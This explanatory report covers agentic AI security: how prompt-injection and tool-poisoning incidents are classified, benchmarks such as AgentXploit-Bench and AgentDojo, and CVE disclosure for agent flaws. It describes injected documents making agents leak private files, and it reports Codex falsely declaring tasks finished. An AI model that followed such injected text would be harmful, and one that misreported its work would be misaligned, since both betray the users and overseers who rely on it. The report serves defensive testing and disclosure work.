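| Framework | Categories that fit the GitHub case |
|---|---|
| OWASP agentic list, official example | Supply-chain vulnerabilities |
| OWASP agentic list, by definition | Goal hijacking; tool misuse; arguably identity and privilege abuse |
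| OWASP list for language models, 2025 | Prompt injection; excessive agency |
| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection; collecting data through an agent's tools; sending data out through a tool call |
| MCP-38 | Indirect prompt injection |

Each of these is defensible, but they lead to different fixes. For supply chains, Sotiropoulos recommends signed components and pinned versions. Those measures would help against the currency converter but do little in the GitHub case, because the genuine GitHub tool can pass every signature check and still return the attacker's text. An engineer who treats the problem as excessive agency would instead ask why the agent can reach private repositories while it reads public ones, and could limit its credentials to the repository it needs.

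The ATLAS classification is longer but describes more of the attack. Each technique marks a point where a defender could intervene: before the model reads the text, when the agent collects the data, or when the data leaves. The office assistant's flaw can be divided into techniques in the same way. If the assistant fetched the supplier's document through an MCP connector, the same passage and leaked file could be classified under either ASI01 or ASI04 in OWASP's list, but the ATLAS steps would not change.

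Another proposed mapping looks mistaken. One of ppcvote's three cases is Freysa, a cryptocurrency agent in a public game whose single rule was never to approve an outgoing transfer. The submission assigns it to goal hijacking, which fits, and to human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09). OWASP defines ASI09 as an attack in which people trust an agent's output too much and approve something harmful, but in Freysa's case a person misled the agent. Anyone who counts ASI09 incidents to decide whether to retrain staff would include a case in which no employee made a mistake.

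Unclear definitions make such errors more likely. Sotiropoulos's slides call ASI01 both "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Agent Behavior Hijack". The slide on cascading failures also has almost the same explanation as the slide on memory poisoning, apparently because someone copied the text and forgot to change it. Someone using that slide to classify incidents could put the same poisoned memory in two categories without noticing the error.

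### What a link between two entries leaves out

Most mappings are many-to-many, so an entry on either side can link to several on the other. This suits attacks that combine several weaknesses, but a link alone doesn't show whether two entries mean the same thing, one contains the other, or they only overlap.

The problem gets worse when people chain mappings together. Suppose one mapping links SAF-T1201 to ATLAS's entry on tool poisoning, and a second links tool poisoning to "review the code before installation". Each link is reasonable, but someone who follows both would use a review before installation to defend against an attack in which the tool behaves well until the review is over.

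Links also don't record the order of events. In the GitHub case, the agent has to read the planted text before it collects and sends the data, but without that order, the three ATLAS labels could equally describe three unrelated weaknesses in one product. MITRE's Attack Flow project records the order by connecting the evidence from an incident in a diagram. This takes more work than adding labels, but it preserves the information needed to find a chokepoint.

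A mapping can also become wrong when the list it refers to changes. Supply-chain risk was the third category in the 2025 OWASP list for language models, but excessive agency is third in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The label "LLM03" is therefore ambiguous without a year. OWASP also replaced "system prompt leakage" with the wider category of hidden context exposure, which includes tool descriptions and policy information. An incident in which an agent revealed its tool descriptions might have fit no 2025 category well but clearly fit the new one. MCP-38 uses the 2025 list, so its links need another review.

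ATT&CK also changes between versions. Version 19 split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April. A program cannot safely reassign an old Defense Evasion link from the tactic's name alone, so someone has to check whether the attacker's action hid the attack or damaged the defences.

A more informative mapping would record the versions, the type of relationship and the reason for it. For SAF-T1201, one link might look like this:

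| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| From | SAF-T1201, MCP Rug Pull Attack, with the date of the copy used |
| To | ATLAS AML.T0110, AI Agent Tool Poisoning, with the ATLAS release number |
| Relationship | Overlaps |
| In common | A change to a tool already in use gives the attacker lasting influence |
| Only in SAF-T1201 | The attacker supplied the tool and waited for approval |
| Only in AML.T0110 | An outsider compromises someone else's benign or built-in tool |
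| Reviewer and date | The person who compared the two texts, and when |

This takes a few minutes per link, which is manageable for a catalogue of a hundred techniques. It would also have exposed the problem with reviewing the code before installation, because the third row from the bottom shows that the attacker waits for approval.

### Why a linked mitigation may not work

A link from a technique to a mitigation records somebody's judgement that the mitigation is relevant. Whether the mitigation works depends on how a company installed it and what the attacker does next. In the currency converter test, "pin the tool definition" gave different results in four situations, though a catalogue could represent all four with one link.

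Mitigations also have to be general because there are far fewer of them than attacks. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and only 44 mitigations for company networks in the October 2026 release of ATT&CK. Even if each technique and sub-technique had only one mitigation, each mitigation would have to cover about 16 of them on average. A mitigation that general can remind engineers what kind of defence to consider, but they still have to design it.

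The software company LatticeFlow's version of the OWASP MCP Top 10 has ten risks and 30 controls, such as keeping passwords and access keys in a secure vault. It also has a layer for tests that would show whether each control passes or fails, but that layer is empty in version 0.1. A company could complete all 30 controls on paper without learning whether an agent can still read a key from its own memory.

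Vectra AI estimates that about 70% of ATLAS mitigations correspond to security controls organisations already know. This is encouraging for a team with a limited budget, but a familiar control may not cover a new attack route. In the Claude Code Action case, a spreadsheet would probably have shown the protection for secrets as present, even though it covered command-line programs and not the file-reading tool.

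MITRE's D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques, links attacks and defences through the things they both affect, such as a file or a login session. This is better than a bare link because it shows why the defence might matter. However, someone must first define the things each attack affects, and D3FEND has not yet done so for the three ATLAS entries on poisoned tools. An automated report based on D3FEND would therefore list no defence against a rug pull, even though pinning and fresh approval are available.

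The engineer could attach the fix test results to the office assistant's mitigation, listing the harness version, date, variants tried, attempts made and leaks observed. "Approval for outside email held all 13 attempted leaks in version 2.3 with the patch, but calendar invitations were not covered" is much more useful to the next engineer than a link to "human approval".

### Seven thousand incidents with four sets of labels

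Problems with individual mappings are harder to see in a large dataset. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* is a public index of more than 7,000 disclosed incidents. According to its front page, every entry is mapped to OWASP's list for language models, OWASP's agentic list, MITRE ATLAS and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Visitors can filter the entries and view charts of incidents by year, severity, category and vendor.

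The front page doesn't explain who or what assigns the mappings, how the index handles doubtful cases or whether a second person checks them. With at least one label per framework, 7,000 entries need at least 28,000 labels. At one minute per label, a person would need more than 460 hours to assign them. Some automation is therefore likely, which is fine if the maintainer measures the errors. Without a published method or error rate, the labels are useful for finding possible examples but much less so for statistics.

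The promise to map every entry to every framework is a problem because some entries don't fit every framework. When a chatbot with no tools gives a customer false information, for example, the incident belongs under misinformation in OWASP's list for language models, but it has no natural place in the agentic list because no agent acted. Giving such incidents an agentic category anyway will make some agent risks look more common than they are, so "not applicable" would be a more accurate label.

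The four frameworks also cover different things. ATLAS describes what an attacker did, while NIST's framework describes how an organisation should manage risk. A link to NIST's framework therefore concerns what the victim might have done before or after the incident, and adding it to a count of ATLAS links would make little sense.

A related index of publications on the same GitHub account gives OWASP's agentic top ten (2025) all ten of its agentic tags. The tags are accurate, because the list covers all ten categories, but they add almost no information. They also run from AGT01 to AGT10, while OWASP's codes run from ASI01 to ASI10, so a program that looks for OWASP's codes would miss the document that defines them.

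Anyone who wants to use the larger dataset for research can test its labels on a random sample of 100 incidents. Two people would read the original source for each incident and choose categories without seeing the index's labels or each other's choices. They would then settle their disagreements and compare the results with the index. If the index were right in 80 cases, its accuracy across the whole dataset would probably be between about 71% and 87%. The two people's disagreements could also reveal problems with the categories themselves. If they can't agree on whether the GitHub case belongs to ASI01 or ASI04, the categories may be at fault rather than the person who labelled the entry.

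Even with perfect labels, the charts wouldn't measure how often attacks happen, because the index can contain only disclosed incidents and some kinds of product attract more researchers than others. OWASP acknowledges a similar limit in its quarterly reports. It describes its round-up for the first quarter of 2026 as not exhaustive, and its July to September edition covers "selected" major incidents. If the bar for supply-chain attacks doubles in a year, there may have been more attacks, more people looking for them, or more cases like GitHub's that someone chose to classify as supply-chain attacks.

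## What do runnable exploit libraries contain, and what does passing them prove?

The vendor's engineer can learn of a weakness from a catalogue entry but still has to build a test for it. A runnable exploit library supplies the test, though some libraries contain little more than the attack.

### The parts of a runnable case

AgentXploit-Bench, the collection that Liang and colleagues released in September 2026, includes a case built on CVE-2025-10236. This is a path traversal flaw in GPT Academic, an open-source assistant for academic writing. When the program merges a document's files, it doesn't check that they all come from the document's own folder, so an outsider can make it read other files on the server. The case runs in containers, which are isolated packages that hold software and everything it needs to run.

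| Part | GPT Academic case | Equivalent for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable version | GPT Academic 3.91 | Harness 2.3 with the recorded model build |
| Pinned environment | One container for the target and another for the attacker, with a five-minute limit | The made-up company, restored from its saved copy |
| Attacker interface | The program's web interface | A supplier's account that can upload documents |
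| Objective | Obtain a secret planted in the target container | Get a canary from the internal folder to an outside mailbox |
| Verifier | Compares the attacker's answer with the planted secret | Looks for that attempt's canary in the mailbox |
| Reset | Fresh containers | Empty memory, clean folders and a new canary |

The attacker interface restricts the attacking program to routes that a real outsider would have, though the program may study the source code beforehand. If the program could read the secret straight from the target's disk, a success would show nothing about the flaw.

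The planted secret is a long identifier that nobody could guess. A model that has memorized the CVE entry can describe the flaw convincingly, but it can't give the right identifier without extracting it from the target.

### How AgentXploit-Bench selects and judges its cases

Liang and colleagues started with CVEs and other public security reports from 2023 to 2025. They used a language model to narrow the list, then checked every remaining case by hand. To qualify, a flaw had to allow a concrete harm, such as running commands or stealing data. The vulnerable version had to run without proprietary infrastructure, and an external program had to be able to confirm the harm deterministically. They also ran a known exploit against each target before admitting it. They ended up with 72 cases from 12 open-source agent projects.

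These criteria make the cases trustworthy, but they exclude hosted products such as ChatGPT, because outsiders have no copy of the servers. They also exclude harms that only a person would recognise, such as a summary that subtly misleads its reader.

AgentXploit, the auditing system tested on these cases, divides its work between two agents. The auditor reads the source code and lists possible attack paths. The attacker tries those paths on the running target and revises its attempts when they fail. Only a separate verifier can read the target's protected data and confirm a success. The exploit must also match a path the auditor reported for the same case. Otherwise, the system could report a difficult flaw, exploit an easier one and get credit for both.

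Liang and colleagues' comparison of AgentXploit with OpenAI's Codex shows why the verifier needs to be independent. Codex worked as a single agent and used the same model as AgentXploit, GPT-5.1-Codex. In 92 of its 216 runs at the default budget, Codex declared that it had finished although the verifier had confirmed no exploit. It had budget left in 88 of those 92 runs.

### What the 59.3% means

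For the main test, each system received the source code and a running target, but no description of the flaw. The figures below are averages over three runs.

| System | All 72 cases | 59 direct paths | 13 indirect paths | Average tokens | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentXploit | 59.3% | 59.3% | 59.0% | 108,000 | 455 seconds |
| Codex, default budget | 38.4% | 40.7% | 28.2% | 29,500 | 62 seconds |
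| Codex, matched budget | 46.3% | 48.0% | 38.5% | 76,000 | 181 seconds |

"Matched" means that both systems had the same limit, but Codex processed about 30% fewer tokens than AgentXploit. Some of the remaining gap could therefore come from Codex's lower token use. This probably isn't the main explanation, because Codex succeeded in only 45.8% of cases in another test where it used 92,000 tokens. The two systems also differ in their instructions and stopping rules, so the experiment can't show how much the division of labour contributed.

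In the study by Liang and colleagues, finding the flaw was harder than exploiting it. The attacker succeeded in 88.0% of cases when given a description of the flaw and the objective, while the auditor found 71.8% of the paths from the source code alone. An exploit record that names the entry point and preconditions therefore saves both defenders and attackers much of the work.

The sample's biggest weakness is that 22 of its 72 cases come from GPT Academic. Two of the 12 projects contribute only one case each. In the first run, AgentXploit succeeded in 86.4% of the GPT Academic cases and 48.0% of the others, while Codex succeeded in 63.6% and 28.0%. AgentXploit led by at least 20 points in both groups, so the comparison holds up fairly well, but 59.3% is too optimistic a forecast of its success on agents from other projects.

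The sample is also small where prompt injection matters most. Only 13 cases begin in outside material that the agent reads later, as the attack on the office assistant did, so one case changes that score by 7.7 points.

The score doesn't count additional vulnerabilities or false alarms. Each verifier checks for one harm, so AgentXploit got no credit for eight further vulnerabilities it found in the same projects. A manual review of its five reports about the coding agent OpenHands found two flaws within the test's scope, one genuine flaw outside it and two false alarms. A company using the system would have to pay someone to sort through such reports.

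### AgentDojo and the choice of attacker

AgentDojo tests an agent in simulated workplaces instead of real products. The paper *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes its four settings: office work, banking, travel and team chat. Each setting has marked places for the attacker's text, such as the body of an email. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks whether a message went out or money moved.

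As a useful control, AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goal as a direct request from the user. If the agent can't achieve the goal even then, a failed attack may only reflect that inability.

AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so testing with them can't reveal a bug in a company's own email connector. The results also depend heavily on which attacks are used. Liang and colleagues tested an agent running GPT-4.1 on the 629 cases. AgentDojo's handwritten attacks succeeded in 41.5% of them, an automated system called AgentVigil in 52.7%, and AgentXploit's attacker in 79.2%, up from 48.0% at the start of 50 rounds of feedback. In the travel setting, the handwritten attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time and AgentXploit's attacker 75.4%. A developer who tested this agent with only the handwritten attacks would have greatly underestimated the risk.

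Reports should give the library version alongside the number of cases. Liang and colleagues used 629 combinations, while *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* gives the number as over 900, so scores from the two sets aren't directly comparable.

A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties, according to *StepGuard* (2026), which uses both benchmarks to test a guard model placed in front of an agent's tools. The helpful instructions matter because a guard could stop many attacks by treating every instruction in outside text as hostile, but the office assistant would then ignore a supplier's genuine request for a signed form.

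### garak and text that looks unsafe

garak, a free scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, contains probes, which send text to a model, and detectors, which look for a particular failure in the response. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* explains that it generates ten responses per prompt by default, flags any failures and reports how often they occurred. It can test many kinds of weakness quickly, from prompt injection to invented software packages.

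However, garak's reference documentation states that the scanner assesses only text output, so a detector could miss a file that the office assistant had already emailed.

A model can also pass a test because it lacks the ability the attack depends on. In an example from NVIDIA, a newer model failed many more tests with encoded instructions than an older one did, probably because it could decode more of them. The older model was harder to attack in this way, but that doesn't make it a more secure choice for an office assistant.

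garak ranks its probes by importance, and the garak documentation proposes two ways to read the top tier. For a model on its own, a pass rate below 40% counts as low. For a deployed system, anything under 100% suggests a possible vulnerability. The stricter reading makes more sense for an agent with access to company files, where one success can be enough to cause harm.

### PyRIT and success judged by another model

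Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes a toolkit for finding weaknesses in AI systems through automated scans, multi-turn attacks and human-led tests. It mainly provides components for building tests, more than a library of finished cases. Users combine attack techniques, prompt collections, connections to the system under test and scorers, which judge the responses. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found no official curated library of attack patterns, although users can build their own. The review was published in June, before version 1.0 of PyRIT.

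The review also found that PyRIT doesn't itself model an agent's permissions or run its tools. A tester could tell the office assistant's model that its administrator role had expired and see whether it still agreed to open a restricted file. This would test the model's answer, but the harness might block the request even if the model agreed. A tester can include the real harness by connecting PyRIT to the complete application, but then needs a separate check on what the application did.

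Many PyRIT scorers are language models. Song (2026), writing for the PyRIT team in *Scoring Scorers*, reports that these scorers could flag harmless answers that sounded dangerous and miss harmful ones that included disclaimers and polite language. In a multi-turn attack, a mistaken "success" also ends the attempt, so the tester may never see whether the next message would have worked.

Such errors matter more as agents become harder to attack. Suppose an attack works in five of 1,000 attempts, and the judge catches all five but also marks 2% of the failed attempts as successes. It will report about 25 successes, of which 20 are false. If a fix then stops the attack completely, the judge will still report about 20, and the vendor may conclude that the fix barely worked.

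Song's team responded by collecting several hundred human-graded examples and measuring each scorer against them. The results apply only to the exact scoring set-up, including the model, instructions and temperature, so a scorer needs to be measured again after a model update. On its *PyRIT Assess* page, the consultancy Rubinlake advises against letting these scores automatically block a software release, and recommends regular runs that a security engineer reviews.

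In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, a framework built on PyRIT that tests agents more directly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* explains that RAMPART's tests evaluate observable outcomes and can run on every code change. When developers give an agent a new tool, they can add a safety test in the same update. RAMPART also repeats tests instead of relying on one attempt. Microsoft's Ram Shankar Siva Kumar told CyberScoop that RAMPART had cut the work of reproducing a flaw, finding variants and testing patches from a week to hours. This is Microsoft's account of its own tool, but the workflow is close to what the office assistant's engineer needs.

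### ai-exploits and practice systems

Protect AI's ai-exploits collection focuses on the tools used to build, train and run models. Kali Linux Tutorials' *AI Exploits* reproduces the project's introduction, which argues that attacks on these tools are far more practical than attacks on a chatbot's input. Many attacks on the tools need no login. SourcePulse's *ai-exploits by protectai* describes the collection as grouping its entries by vulnerable tool. The entries contain modules for Metasploit, a program that runs exploits, and templates for Nuclei, which scans servers for known flaws. Some also cover attacks that go through a victim's browser.

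These entries supply the attack, but the user still has to install the right vulnerable version and decide what would prove the harm. A scanner match is a reason to investigate, and a clean scan covers only the flaws that have templates.

The libraries also differ in how well their cases keep up with the field. AppSec Santa, a review site, dates garak 0.14.0 to February 2026, and version 0.15.0 has since been released. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / protectai / ai-exploits issue stats* lists only 13 accepted contributions to ai-exploits, five of them in the year before its 2025 count. That suggests occasional upkeep at the time, but doesn't show that the library was maintained in 2026.

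| Library | What it stores | What counts as success | How cases enter or leave | Activity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentXploit-Bench | Vulnerable products with complete test environments | An external check confirms the harm | Researchers admit a case after a known exploit works | Released in September |
| AgentDojo | Simulated workplaces, ordinary tasks and attackers' goals | Code finds the harmful change | Researchers can extend the tasks, attacks and defences | New studies in June and August used it |
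| garak | Probes and detectors | A detector finds the unwanted text | Contributors add plug-ins; the lowest tier includes duplicated and deprecated probes | New versions |
| PyRIT | Attack techniques, prompts and scorers | A scorer, often another model, judges the response | Contributors submit additions on GitHub | Versions 1.0 in July and 1.1 in September, according to Rubinlake |
| ai-exploits | Exploit modules and scanning templates | The exploit runs or the scanner finds a match | Contributors submit changes on GitHub | No clear sign of maintenance |

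Practice systems are deliberately vulnerable so that people can learn to recognise an attack without endangering anyone's data. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security References* lists several, including Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent and MyLLMBank, a fictional bank with an AI assistant. These systems can also help to check a new testing tool, since a scanner that finds nothing in one of them probably isn't working. Solving every exercise demonstrates the player's skill, but not the safety of the player's own product.

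### What a pass shows

Passing can mean two things, so a buyer who sees a high score needs to know which one it measures. AgentXploit-Bench tests whether an auditing system can find and exploit flaws, and AgentDojo tests whether an agent can resist attacks while completing its ordinary tasks.

A pass supports only the claim that a particular version of an agent, with particular settings, did not produce the harm the verifier checks for in the tester's attempts. For example, another engineer can check the claim that "Office assistant 2.4 leaked no canary in 300 attempts with these 30 documents." The broader claim that "the assistant resists prompt injection" also covers attacks nobody tried and harms nobody measured, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks showed how badly such conclusions can fail.

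An agent that gets a clean report from an auditing system may still be vulnerable. Suppose a company audits 200 agents, half of which have one flaw like those in AgentXploit-Bench. At a 59% success rate, the system would find 59 of the 100 flaws and give the other 41 vulnerable agents clean reports. If it had no false positives, 141 agents would get clean reports, and 29% of those would be vulnerable. At the 48% success rate from outside GPT Academic, the figure would be 34%. Both figures are lower than the original 50% risk, but a clean report is still a poor reason to skip a manual review of an agent that can move money.

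The largest gap is in testing hosted products. A tester can send garak's probes or PyRIT's attacks to a hosted agent with the owner's permission, but usually can't pin its version, inspect its protected data or restore its earlier state. AgentDojo can test a hosted model with simulated tools, but the vendor's real harness may behave differently. Only the vendor can build the equivalent of an AgentXploit-Bench case for its own servers, so customers can judge that test only if the vendor publishes enough about it.

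### Old cases and familiar tests

AgentXploit-Bench includes cases from AutoGPT 0.4.2. They remain good evidence about that version, but a current agent might pass them only because it no longer contains the affected function. Before counting a pass, the engineer should confirm that the current agent still has an equivalent feature and that the attack can reach it.

Some cases stop running. Liang and colleagues warn that outside packages and services may disappear. The test software can also change. For example, PyRIT 1.0 removed old interfaces, so scripts written for earlier versions need to be converted. A case that crashes before the attack begins should appear in the results as "not run". If the software records it as "no leak", the agent will seem to become safer as more tests stop working.

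An attack that no longer works on any current model can stay in the library as a regression test. It shouldn't count when comparing products, because every product will get the same result. garak's lowest tier is a reasonable compromise because it keeps old probes available but gives them little weight.

Another problem with public cases is contamination, since the model may have seen the test or its solution during training. An auditing system might then recall a flaw instead of finding it, just as some patches in Shen and colleagues' study appeared to come from memory. Contamination also affects defences, because a model trained on AgentDojo's published attacks may have learned to resist only their wording.

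Liang and colleagues tested for one form of memorisation by renaming functions and variables, removing comments and moving the vulnerable files in 20 cases, while keeping the flaws intact. The auditor's success rate fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%, so it wasn't relying much on familiar names. Across 60 paired attempts, it found the flaw in both versions in 39, only in the original in four, and only in the altered version in two. But a model that had memorised that a certain program mishandles file paths could still look for the same behaviour under a new name. Liang and colleagues don't claim that their results are free of contamination.

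Another of their experiments suggests that testing with public attacks may overstate how well defences work. On AgentDojo, AgentXploit's attacker normally starts from the researchers' own collection of attack patterns. When they replaced that collection with patterns from four earlier research projects, the final success rate fell from 79.2% to 49.6%. GPT-4.1 may have learned to resist the published patterns, or those patterns may have suited the tasks less well, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

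Recent flaws that the model couldn't have seen in training would make a better test, especially if the testers kept them private. But outsiders couldn't inspect a private case for a faulty verifier. A library could keep new cases private for one round of testing, then publish and replace them.

### Running the cases safely

A runnable exploit can damage a real system, so the tester should run both the attacker and the vulnerable software on an isolated system with no company data, working passwords or route to other internal machines. If the agent needs a hosted model, the network can allow that one connection and block everything else. Containers on the same computer share part of its operating system, so a separate virtual machine is safer for exploits that run commands.

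The office assistant's test already uses a made-up company and canaries, but its mail server must also be unable to deliver messages outside the test. Code from a public exploit library should also run inside the isolated system, because a stranger wrote it to break into software.

Scanning templates need particular care because one wrong setting can run them against thousands of addresses. Nobody should run them against a live service to see whether it is vulnerable. Testing even a copy requires the owner's explicit authorisation, which must list in writing the permitted systems, accounts, methods and dates, and name someone to contact if something goes wrong. If the agent connects to another company's service, the agent owner's permission doesn't cover that service, so testers can replace it with a simulation.

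Records of an attack can be as sensitive as the attack itself. Rubinlake recommends access controls for everything PyRIT stores, which it says includes harmful prompts, responses and possibly leaked data.

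## Which agent flaws get a public record, and which do not?

Liang and colleagues could build AgentXploit-Bench only from flaws that were already public. Many agent flaws never become public. A vendor may reject the report, pay for it and publish nothing, or fix a hosted service without telling its customers.

### From private report to public record

Suppose the finder sends the office assistant's exploit record to the vendor.

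1. **Triage:** an engineer checks whether the report is new and tries to reproduce the attack.
2. **Decision:** the vendor accepts the finding as a vulnerability or rejects it, for example as expected behaviour.
3. **Bounty:** if the vendor pays rewards, its staff decide whether the finding is within the programme's scope.
4. **Fix:** the engineers write and test a repair.
5. **Advisory and CVE:** the vendor publishes a notice, and an authorised organisation publishes a CVE record that links to it or to another public account of the flaw.

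Triage has become harder because AI tools produce so many reports. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, participants complained of duplicates, false positives and reports of flaws the AI had invented. Stig Palmquist, who works with open-source maintainers, said the length of AI-written reports can hide the genuine findings. A short record with a verifier and a control test has a better chance of getting through triage.

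Whether a flaw earns a bounty doesn't determine whether it gets a public advisory. In February 2026, the Model Context Protocol project's page for its example servers listed flaws in them as ineligible for a reward, because the bounty covered only the software development kits (SDKs) that Anthropic maintains. The same page linked to published advisories about those servers. Someone who is told a flaw is "out of scope" should therefore ask whether the vendor is ruling out only the reward or the whole report.

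### Who can assign a CVE number

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign CVE numbers, each within a defined scope such as one vendor's products. Under CVE Program rules that took effect on 25 August 2026, the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign a number.

If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root must direct another authority to assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

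The vendor has more control while the flaw is private. If it denies there is a vulnerability, the finder has to use the dispute process. If it accepts the flaw but won't assign a number, the finder can ask an authority of last resort. MITRE has this role for suppliers that aren't CNAs, and it accepts a finder's request when the supplier won't make one or can't be reached. The 72-hour limit applies only to public flaws, so a finder whose vendor stalls has a reason to publish early.

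The August rules also cover secrecy clauses. An authority must offer a way to request a number without terms that restrict assigning or publishing it. A vendor that accepts requests only through a bounty programme with such terms gives up its right to handle them first. However, the rule doesn't release a finder who has already signed a secrecy agreement.

When a vendor calls something a vulnerability, other authorities should normally agree, but no equivalent rule applies when a vendor denies that something is one. If an authority still can't decide whether something is a vulnerability after a good-faith effort, it should assign the number.

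### Hosted services, models and prompt injection

An authority may not refuse to assign a number solely because the product is a cloud service or uses AI. If every known affected product exists only as a hosted service, the record must have a tag to show this.

But the rules don't require a number for every hosted flaw. They recommend disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when someone other than the vendor has to act or assess the risk. If an agent can send data out, customers need to find out whether it already has, even after the vendor has repaired its own servers. The vendor may argue that the repair leaves customers with nothing to do, but that argument is weak in this case.

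The rules don't mention prompt injection by name. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a working group had drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products, including prompt injection, should get CVE numbers. The group thought most of the problems arise in applications, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA similarly argues that individual models are usually the wrong scope for a CVE number, and that the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around them. Zafran's *No CVE no problem the dangerous blind spot in AI security* describes the working group's early view as depending on the injection's effect, so that one that only gets past a detector would generally not qualify, while one that produces a conventional weakness could.

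The general rules give a rough idea of how an authority might treat different findings about the office assistant.

| Finding | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| With default settings, a supplier's document can make the assistant send out an internal file | A vulnerability, because an outsider gains access to private data |
| A reworded passage gets past a filter that the vendor describes as imperfect | Usually no number for the bypass alone |
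| An administrator turns off a documented approval step, and a file leaks | Usually no number, because an authorised user made the change |
| The vendor's fix covers email but leaves calendar invitations open | The authority may assign a new number or reuse the old one |
| A stranger publishes a tool that steals files from anyone who installs it | No number, because malicious code is not itself a vulnerability |

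The first row has a close precedent in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. A flaw recorded as CVE-2024-3303 let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The record appears on *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security centre. It has an ordinary list of affected versions and a CWE entry, CWE-1427, for failing to neutralise input used in a model's prompt. However, CIRCL also reproduces guidance that indirect prompt injection may need a different entry if the root cause is trust in a third-party source.

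This system has no obvious way to record that a model has become easier to mislead. If a company's browser agent became easier to attack after the company switched it from Claude Sonnet 5 to Claude Mythos 5, it would be hard to say which product contained the flaw or which version fixed it.

### The dispute over MCP's local command interface

In MCP's local mode, stdio, a harness starts a tool server as a program on the same computer, using a command it takes from a configuration. This is harmless when the computer's owner writes the configuration, but if a product lets an outsider supply it, the outsider can choose what the computer runs.

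OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published in spring 2026, calls this a critical vulnerability in the design of Anthropic's official SDKs. The security company reports that it ran commands on six live platforms and found vulnerable products that didn't require a login. In Windsurf, a coding tool, a prompt injection could reach the interface without user action. OX wanted the SDKs to allow only listed commands or start only servers declared in a manifest, so that every product built on them would inherit the protection.

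According to OX, Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected", on the grounds that developers are responsible for cleaning the input. The Model Context Protocol maintainers state their general position in the project's security policy: a malicious local server can already run any code because the user has started it, so the SDK doesn't protect the client and server from each other. They add that the local mode "is not a sandbox". Reports are still in scope if an attacker can reach the affected SDK code through a remote connection or escape a sandbox.

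The policy explains why a program that someone has chosen to run is already trusted, but it doesn't fully answer OX, whose worst cases involve an outsider making that choice in the owner's place. Still, OX hasn't shown that the fix belongs in the SDK. The local mode exists to start whatever program the developer chooses, and a list of permitted commands can fail if one of them can launch anything else. OX's table includes such a case in Upsonic, where attackers could bypass the list through the arguments to a package installer.

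Under the CVE Program's rules, when a flaw comes from using another product's specification, each vulnerable implementation gets its own CVE number if there is a secure way to use the specification. Otherwise, the specification gets a single number. Developers can use the local mode safely by setting the commands in advance, so separate numbers seem right. OX's table lists flaws in ten products, although two rows share a number, probably by mistake. It marks three products as patched, six as reported and one as having a warning.

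LiteLLM users can look up its number and install the patch, but users of a small product that OX never examined have no record to find, even if the product makes the same mistake. OX, which sells tools that detect the problem, gives figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Those figures don't show how many such products there are, because a copy of the SDK is exposed only if untrusted input can reach the command.

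Some protection is possible without changing the SDKs. The Model Context Protocol's *MCP client security requirements for local server* proposes that clients show the full command and get the user's consent before they install a local server. This would help someone who clicks a malicious installation link. It would help much less in a web application where the attacker fills in the form, because the attacker could also give the consent.

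Anthropic had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation the previous December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*. Changes to the protocol are therefore no longer up to Anthropic alone.

### Three ways a case can end

GitLab's prompt injection flaw has a full public record, which lists the affected versions, from 16.0 until the fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. Administrators who host GitLab themselves can therefore check whether they need the update. But the linked technical report and exploit require permission to view, so most administrators can't replay the attack to test the update.

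In the Hacktron case, OpenAI fixed its sign-on flaw and paid a bounty, but the detailed public account came from the researchers. If they had said nothing, everyone else would have depended on OpenAI to explain what had happened, and other companies with similar sign-on systems would have missed a useful warning.

ShadowLeak shows the problem with quietly fixing a hosted service. OpenAI's repair protected every customer at once, without thousands of administrators having to install an update. But it didn't help customers find out whether the agent had already sent someone's email to an outsider, which their own network logs would not have recorded.

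| Ending | What a customer can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Full advisory, as with GitLab | Whether the installed version is affected | Often the exploit, and so whether the fix works |
| Bounty, with publication left to the finder, as with OpenAI's sign-on system | Whatever the finder chooses to publish | Everything, if the finder stays silent |
| Fix on a hosted service before any public account, as with ShadowLeak | Little without the vendor's logs | Whether the attack reached the customer before the fix |

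A useful notice for a hosted agent would give the dates when the flaw was present, the features it affected and the log entries an attack would leave. CVE records can use dates in place of version numbers, but customers can check for those log entries only if the vendor keeps logs that record them and gives customers access.

### Why OpenClaw has so many advisories

OpenClaw has more public security advisories than many users can follow. Gooding (2026) reports in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* that the project published over 200 advisories on GitHub within three weeks of going viral, and that only some had CVE numbers. Ristig and Hill (2026) report in *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks* that the total had passed 255 by spring.

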